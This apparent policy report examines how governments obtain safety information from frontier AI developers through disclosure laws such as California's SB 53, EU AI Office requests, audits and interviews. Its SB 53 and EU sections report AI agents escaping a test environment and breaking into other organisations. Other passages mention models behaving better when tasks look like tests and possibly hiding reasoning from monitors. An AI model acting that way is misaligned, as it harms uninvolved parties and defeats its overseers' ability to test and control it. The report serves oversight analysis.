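# How governments can get safety information from AI developers: written disclosure, audits, site visits and structured questioning

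## What governments need to know, and the ways of asking

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies do this work, mostly in the United States and China, and they are usually the first to learn what a new model can do, how it fails and whether the safeguards around it hold. Governments that want to know the same things have to get most of them from the companies. They can require published reports, send formal questions, order audits, put officials on the premises or interview the people who build the models. All of these are ways of eliciting information, which here means getting a company or its staff to reveal what they know. (AI testers use "elicitation" for something else, the drawing out of a model's full abilities.)

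So far governments know rather little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, concluded that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems, how they watch for emerging risks, and how well the safeguards work. Later in 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said policymakers were poorly equipped to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter gave no specific justification for its claims, so officials could not learn from it what the employees had seen at work that persuaded them.

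### What the companies know

The gap in what governments know starts with models the public has never used. Developers can have internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell, and they use them in their own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this internal use differs from a public release. Staff often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may let a model read the company's code, write experimental code and launch training runs. When a company releases a model to the public, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so a regulator learns something even if the company stays silent. Regulators get no such information from internal use. Internal systems also keep changing. A company may assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and give it new tools throughout February,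 so the assessment no longer describes the model by March.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) applies the term "privileged tasks" to uses of a model that shape the developer's own research and infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating other models or doing safety research. A hidden fault in a model that does this work could also affect the next model.

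For a fuller inventory there is Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Several of its authors were working at Google DeepMind, so it is partly a developer's view of what developers could reasonably hand over. The proposal has three groups of information:

- Development and deployment: training methods, data, the objectives that training rewards, training runs now under way or planned, and what people use the models for.
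- Risks and harms: results of internal and external tests, evidence of dangerous abilities, and incidents, including near misses.
- Mitigations: safeguards, security standards, staff screening and internal review, including the occasions when these procedures failed or nobody applied them.

Only governments would receive the first group, which is full of trade secrets. Information about risks and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports.

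This inventory has no separate row for disagreement among staff or for how the company decided to release a model. These topics come up later, when officials follow up on what they have read. In the scheme Kolt and colleagues describe, an official who has read a developer's report may ask for more information, for example about design decisions and organisational processes. So even in a system built on documents, officials learn how a company makes decisions by asking follow-up questions.

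*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario that shows why that account matters. A company is about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy. Some of its scientists argue that the safeguards against biological misuse will not hold once the weights are public. Others disagree, the executives side with them, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. An official who read only the final safety assessment would learn what the executives concluded but could easily miss that some scientists had disagreed.

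### What governments want it for

One purpose is early warning. Wasil and colleagues propose that a government agency regularly interview employees of frontier companies about the most impressive and most worrying abilities they have seen, how much AI is speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture. They had found a gap in the reporting rules of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Developers had to report the results of safety tests, but if a researcher noticed a worrying ability during development, outside any formal test, the company did not have to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but any rule that relies on formal tests will have the same gap.

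The US Department of Defense has tried to buy early warning. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, its contracts with frontier companies state that the companies can help it "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this claim dubious, pointing out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Her objection is fair, because a developer that has just been surprised by its own model is an unreliable source of early warning.

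Enforcement requires firmer evidence, and Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in getting it. To establish that a law covers an internal system, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how staff use it. Often the regulator cannot compel a company to disclose those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Even an official with the power to demand code, data and weights "on request" has to know which company to write to and what to ask for.

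Rule-makers can manage with less detail, but they need the information before they start drafting. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Emergency response depends mostly on speed and on reaching the right person. Wasil and colleagues imagine a junior official who gets a credible warning and does not know whom to tell, or who tells a superior who does not understand why a model that automates AI research is a security problem. If the danger is stolen or published model weights, a late answer is worth very little because nobody can recall them.

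These purposes conflict. Evidence for enforcement has to withstand challenge, so a sensible company will have lawyers check every sentence. Those lawyers will remove the tentative concerns that early warning depends on.

### Six ways of asking

| Method | What it is | Who picks the question | Who picks the evidence | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written disclosure | Information a developer sets down and publishes or files, in a format fixed in advance | Lawmakers, or the developer itself | The developer | None before the next report |
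| Request for information | A formal written demand from an authority to a named company, with a deadline and penalties | The authority | The developer, unless the authority can name the document it wants | By another letter |
| Audit | An outside party's check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence | Whoever wrote the standard | The auditor, within the agreed access | Yes, within the standard |
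| Site visit | Work by outsiders at the company, or inside its systems, where they choose what to look at | The visitors | The visitors | Yes, on the spot |
| Structured questioning | An interview that puts planned questions in a planned order and leaves room for follow-ups | The interviewer | The person answering, mostly from memory | Yes, at once |
| Embedded assessor | An outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material | The assessor, within agreed terms | The assessor, from what the company opens up | Yes, for as long as the stay lasts |

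In practice the methods overlap. An auditor may interview staff, and an embedded assessor may read thousands of pages. Supervision, the continuing oversight of banks or reactors by officials who can demand information and act on it, uses nearly all of these methods.

In a questionnaire from *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked companies what level of safety testing they require before broad internal use of a frontier model. Companies had to select one option from a list that started at "no formal risk management requirements", which gives usefully comparable answers. But the institute chose only the question and the options, and left the answer to the companies. It could not compel a reply, and a selected option does not show what happened the last time a deadline was close.

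*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on structured interviews with 25 researchers, many of them current or former staff of frontier companies. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers first explained how they would protect anonymity, then covered the same three subjects in order: whether AI will automate AI research, how organisations decide on deployment and should respond, and what rules or red lines might help. Everyone got the same questions, so the answers were comparable, but an interviewer could still follow up on an unexpected remark. A government would find it harder to offer such comfortable terms, and people speak differently to an official who may open a case than to an academic who promises anonymity.

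*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), the main comparative study of who does the auditing, examines nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the work where risks were severe or poorly understood, checking was expensive, or evidence was sensitive. Private parties did most of the auditing of radio devices, which are numerous and do little harm. From these cases, the study derives three steps for choosing an auditor: deciding how critical the audit is, working out who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access, and then picking an auditor whose independence and resources fit.

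For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in critical tests that look inside a model. Private auditors under public oversight could handle routine benchmarks, security audits and governance audits, which check whether a company's risk management and other procedures meet the rules. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU may need hundreds of public employees for this, and that auditors will need access to facilities and security systems as well as models. They describe how regimes are set up and assume that well-matched ones work, but they do not measure whether the audits caught anything. Their scheme gives governance audits to private firms, although these audits come closest to how a company makes its decisions and rest mainly on documents. They say private auditors tend to be lenient when the audited company picks and rehires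 them, and propose accreditation and penalties for bad audits to counter this.

A government can also test the model directly instead of relying on the company's account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes automated question sets, tasks that a model has to complete on its own, attacks by human experts on its safeguards, and studies of whether people do better with its help than without. The quickest tests take a few days and the most thorough take several weeks. The institute calls the result a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and it considers the science too young to certify that a system is safe. Testers still need to talk to the company, so the institute asks for regular technical discussions with the teams that know the model best. Tests show what a model does under test conditions, but not why the executives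 released it, what contrary evidence they had, or what else the company is running.

### Correct answers and complete ones

A company's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything relevant. Suppose a developer runs eleven tests of whether its new model helps a novice make a pathogen. Ten results are reassuring and one is not, and the safety report accurately lists only the ten. A checker who compares the report with the data files from those ten tests will find no errors. To discover the eleventh test, she needs another source, such as the log of every test run, the bill from the contractor who ran it, or an engineer she can ask which results were left out.

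The omission may be innocent. The staff may have thought the eleventh test was badly designed, and they may have been right. Kolt and colleagues list misreporting among the obstacles to their scheme, noting that reports may be inaccurate or incomplete, either deliberately or by accident. Inaccuracy and incompleteness need different remedies. Fining companies for false statements helps make reports accurate, but it does much less to make them complete as long as the company picks the evidence.

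When a government fails to learn something, one of three obstacles is usually in the way.

The company may be hiding the information. Kolt and colleagues list ordinary motives for this: trade secrets, reputation, legal liability and the fear that competitors will not disclose theirs. They suggest sanctions for misreporting and legal protection for what a company reports. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests offering companies access to energy and help with security in return for information about their internal systems. Someone who wants to conceal information can do so in an interview as well as in writing, unless the questioner has evidence to check the answers against.

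In other cases, the company itself does not know the answer. The AI Security Institute treats it as an open scientific question whether tests can reveal everything a model can do. Governments cannot obtain measurements that nobody has made, however they ask, so the remedy is more testing. Disclosure duties can make the problem worse, because a company that must publish its test results has a reason to test less rigorously.

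In other cases, somebody at the company knows the information but nobody has written it down. An engineer may have noticed that a model behaves better when a task looks like a test, and mentioned it over lunch. A team may remember that a review took one afternoon because the launch date was fixed. Requests for documents won't uncover this kind of knowledge, so it offers the strongest case that governments can learn more from conversation than from documents.

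A company's reply to a government official may report no problem because the lawyer who signed it is concealing one, because the company never looked, or because the lawyer is honest but has never met the engineer who knows of one. From outside the company, the official cannot tell which of these happened.

The record from AI alone is too short to show which method works against which obstacle. Six of the ten cases below come from AI, mostly from 2025 and 2026: California's disclosure law, the European AI Office's written questions, the new audit rules, an outside investigation at OpenAI, embedded assessors, and public hearings together with employees who speak out. These cases are the closest to the problem, but in most of them nobody outside the companies can yet say what stayed hidden. The other four, which have longer records or facts that somebody could check independently, are pollution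 audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, bank and nuclear inspection, the questioning of Iraqi weapons scientists, and experiments on interviewing. The same four questions apply to every case: what did the outsiders ask, what came out, what did they miss, and who controlled the evidence?

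## Written disclosure by law: California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) tests how much a state can learn from documents alone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that would have required yearly outside audits. Instead of audits, SB 53 requires companies to write a set of documents, some for the public and some only for the state.

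### Who must disclose what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

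Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

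| Document | Who must produce it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk results only from large ones | The public | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
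| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A large developer's safety framework describes how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but once it publishes them it has to comply with them, and the state can fine it if it doesn't.

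The transparency report mostly contains basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may include all this in the model report they would have published anyway.

The two documents that go to the state are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. An incident report needs only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a page for filing both, titled *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. From January 2027 it must also publish a yearly anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed.

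Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to incidents that actually cause harm.

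New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which became law in December 2025, is nearly a copy of SB 53. Kwon and Casper found a few relevant differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California, it also requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, which gives officials a list of the companies they oversee. But RAISE has no equivalent of California's protections for employees who report dangers.

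### The first year

The first public dispute came within six weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Wiener said at a conference that month that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

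In July, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had to report this under any of the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death, so SB 53 would not require a report of the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody got hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

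Arnold and Llerena thought it was open to question whether the incident involved deception, because nobody outside yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought one could argue that the test had not been designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition was the hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. More broadly, they object that a company has to know whether an event involved deception and raised catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report it, but officials need the report to find that out.

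State officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Californians learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators it had let in. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A spokesperson for the Office defended the narrower scope, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general principle, but this incident was highly relevant because an unreleased frontier model autonomously attacked an uninvolved company.

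Newsom's office said lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change, but the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it applies to. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules recognising equivalent federal reporting standards, but it cannot redefine an incident, so changing that threshold will take another bill.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would help in cases where a developer has nothing to report because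 it was not monitoring its models.

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both far broader than SB 53. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the complaint also accuses the company of misleading consumers and the public. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

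People outside the Office can't easily tell whether companies are filing what SB 53 does require. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her committee may not find out soon. The clause that lets the Office pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature does not mention the summaries of internal risk, and another clause restricts those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

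### What the documents contain

Developers were publishing safety frameworks and model reports before California required them, so researchers have had time to study what is in them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A hypothetical company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could improve a good deal just by adopting each other's practices.

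All 12 scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Most scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified yet, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

There are reasons to treat the low totals with caution. The scoring criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and Siméon Campos, who helped design them, also co-wrote the study. The scores measure only whether a commitment appears in the document, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The finding about vague wording is more reliable, and more important for SB 53. A company that promises to pause when a model passes a stated score can be fined for breaking that promise. If it promises to consider pausing as appropriate, it is hard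 to see how the attorney general could prove a breach. Because the law fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, it gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

The law does not require enough detail to prevent this. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how much detail frameworks must include as one of the choices California still has to make.

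Model reports contain harder evidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three spring 2025 reports with STREAM, a standard for what such a report should include. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts judged each item separately. All three authors then settled the disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

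At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria, fully or in part. Individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a statement of what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports then available, so the average report presumably met fewer criteria.

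Two of their examples show how accurate figures can mislead readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using an easier format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, where they have to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. An official relying on OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote the report, so there is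 no reason to suspect that OpenAI chose the easier format to mislead readers.

STREAM also has items for how long staff had to interpret the results before release and for any notable disagreement about what the results meant, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose either.

Written disclosures give the least information about models that stay inside the company. Kwon and Casper compared the wording of SB 53 and RAISE with the EU's AI Act and a proposed federal law. Both state laws require a public transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. Both also require a company's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The company decides which changes to a model are big enough to need a new disclosure. The state receives a summary without the underlying test data, and no one has a duty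 to check the summary.

*Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify it. But Kwon and Casper could find no independent verification mechanism in the Act, and its text supports them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) goes further and says the law provides merely "disclosure of intentions". That slightly understates the law, which also requires a company to do what its framework promises, though enforcing this depends on someone noticing when it doesn't.

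### Why silence is hard to read

Suppose a developer's quarterly summary contains nothing about whether its internal model can hide its reasoning from monitors. An official could take the omission as a good sign, a bad sign, or no evidence either way. Economists have a theory about which of these interpretations is right.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that under some conditions a company cannot hide a bad result by staying silent. Suppose a model's safety lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Everyone knows that each company has tested its model, and a company can prove its result at no cost but cannot fake it. If all companies kept quiet, officials would assume the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 0.25, so companies above 0.25 publish too, then those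 above 0.125, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. In the end, officials take silence as a sign of the worst possible result, and companies with better results publish them without being required to by law.

Ronald Dye found the important exception in 1985: unravelling stops if a company might have no evidence. Let p be the probability that a company has test evidence, and let v be the safety that officials assume when they hear nothing. Companies without evidence have to stay silent. Companies with evidence publish if x is above v and stay silent if it is below. Officials know all this, so v has to equal the average safety of the silent companies, who come in two groups:

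- Untested companies are a share 1 − p of all companies, and their average safety is 1/2.
- Companies hiding a bad result are a share pv, and their average safety is v/2.

The average over both groups is therefore

v = [(1 − p)/2 + pv²/2] / [(1 − p) + pv]

and multiplying out gives

(p/2)v² + (1 − p)v − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

With p = 0.5, v is about 0.41. With p = 0.9 it is about 0.24. For 1,000 companies, the numbers work out like this:

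| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assumed from silence (v) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Silent because they have no evidence | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Silent because they are hiding a result below v | 207 | 216 | 90 |
| Publishing | 293 | 684 | 900 |
| Share of silent companies that are hiding something | 29% | 68% | 90% |

When half of companies have evidence, a company whose model scores 0.3 can stay silent and be treated as if its model scored 0.41, because most of the other silent companies have no evidence to publish. When nine in ten have evidence, the same company does better by publishing its score.

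A government that wants to infer something from a company's silence therefore has to reduce the innocent explanations for it. It can require the tests, which sets p to 1 and brings back unravelling. Or it can find out from records or staff whether the company ran them. If the company ran the tests but won't show the results, officials can assume the worst.

Finding out whether a company has run tests is less burdensome than requiring them, but a company known to have run none is still assumed to have an average model, at 0.5. If it suspects that its model is worse than average, and it would have to reveal whatever it found, it is better off not testing. SB 53 comes close to this arrangement for models used internally. It requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but sets no minimum for what an assessment must include. Arnold and Llerena warn that this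 kind of reporting duty gives companies an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. A company's own framework may oblige it to run some assessments, but the company may have promised few.

The real situation is more complicated than the model. Evidence about safety is not a single number, and the o3 virology scores show that a true result can still mislead. Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold results, such as protecting trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but they can also use these reasons to conceal bad results.

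SB 53 lets a company redact a published document but sensibly requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers then know that the information exists. The Act has no matching rule for a test that a company leaves out of a summary, although an omission that misled readers might count as a misleading statement. A list of every test run, even without the results, would remove much of the ambiguity and would take very little work.

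### What fixed formats are good for

Outsiders can compare documents written in a common format. Stelling and colleagues ranked 12 companies without needing anyone's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had included the human scores on the virology test, so Reed and colleagues could see that Google DeepMind had left them out.

Published documents also leave a record. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for each material change. False statements can bring a fine, and a written claim gives the attorney general more definite evidence of what a company said than a remark at a meeting usually does.

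Lawmakers have to write a disclosure law's questions in advance. California's decided in 2025 that a reportable incident would involve injuries, enormous damage or a model deceiving its developer, and the first big incident did not clearly fit. Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report it, the form would have given the state a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what policymakers needed to know by then: how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. An official would think to ask about nearly all of these only after hearing an outline of the incident, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to ask follow-up questions. Bonta opened his own investigation, but only after the companies had made the breach public.

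## Formal written questions: the European AI Office in 2026

Unlike California's officials, European officials can ask developers follow-up questions. Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can send developers written questions, and the Commission can fine a company for a bad answer. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They support the Act's main duty for developers of the most advanced models, which is to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

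### The legal steps

The first formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, as well as "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company must supply, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can ask it to send a request. The company's legal representatives or lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

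Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Article 91 does not specify who attends, whether officials can ask for a particular engineer, or whether anyone keeps a record. Officials may also hold a dialogue before later steps. For example, they can use one to find out about internal testing, safeguards and procedures before asking for access to a model under Article 92. This is the closest the office comes to structured questioning about a model, but the Commission cannot fine a company for refusing to take part.

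The AI Office can test a model itself if written answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, as well as every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company turn off logging that would show what the evaluators were looking at.

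Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92, and not just a written answer, has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the company offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The implementing rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach.

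Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, far above California's $1 million per violation. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings, and then give the company at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

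SB 53 penalises false and misleading statements. Article 101 also covers incomplete answers, which matters if a company has eleven test results and hands over only ten. But officials can only tell that an answer is incomplete by comparing it with the question, so this protection depends on how well they wrote the question.

### Interviews about products, letters about models

None of these powers allows officials to enter a developer's offices or require its staff to answer questions in person about a model. EU lawmakers created such powers in July 2026, but for AI systems rather than models. In the Act, a model is the trained network, and a system is a product built with it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built with GPT models.

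The new powers are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office is now solely responsible for overseeing systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A law firm's account on Mondaq (2026) adds that the office also oversees AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, *Article 75a*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, allows inspectors to enter business premises in the EU, copy records, ask staff for oral or written explanations, and record the answers. Agence Europe compared the inspection powers in a draft of the amendments with those in competition law.

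| | Models | AI systems that the AI Office oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Yes | Yes, either as a simple request, which a company may decline, or as a binding decision |
| Access to the technology | Yes, up to the level that employees have | Yes, with explanations |
| Entering premises | No | Yes, if they are in the EU |
| Questioning staff | Only in a structured dialogue | Yes, during an inspection |
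| Maximum fine for misleading answers | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million |

In practice the two columns may overlap, because an inspector who asks an engineer how ChatGPT's safeguards work will probably hear something about the model too. Article 75a restricts the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the Regulation covers models as well as systems. No court has considered whether the AI Office could use a product inspection to gather information about a model. Its inspectors can't enter premises outside the EU, and the best-known developers do most of their research in the United States. The Office would also find it hard to justify inspecting a product to ask about something that happened during an internal test.

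### From voluntary talks to formal requests

Developers' duties applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office received information from companies and held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers where the talks are not sufficient.

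In spring 2026 the Commission tried to get access to two models with strong hacking abilities. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May without waiting for a demand. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its model Mythos, but had no access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided a question about whether it had asked for any. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it too depends on companies' consent, so the lack of legal power can't fully explain why the Commission had no access. The Commission also seemed unprepared. It had not decided which of its bodies would use the access OpenAI was offering, and Regnier gave no specifics about how they would keep it secure.

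By June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed out that from August developers would have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access. At the time, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The first formal requests went out at the end of August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. Boursorama (2026) reports that Virkkunen announced them on LinkedIn that weekend and that the Commission gave details on Tuesday 1 September, so the letters themselves may have gone out earlier. There were two sets:

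- Safety and security: how developers protect their models, how they use independent outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.
- Copyright: how companies comply with EU copyright rules, and what data they trained their models on.

Mondaq reports that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Boursorama gives the same number for both sets of questions combined. The Commission did not name any recipients.

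On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One subject was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

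On 9 November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had replied to the first requests and that officials were analysing the answers. She also said that the AI Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a spokesperson's account in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

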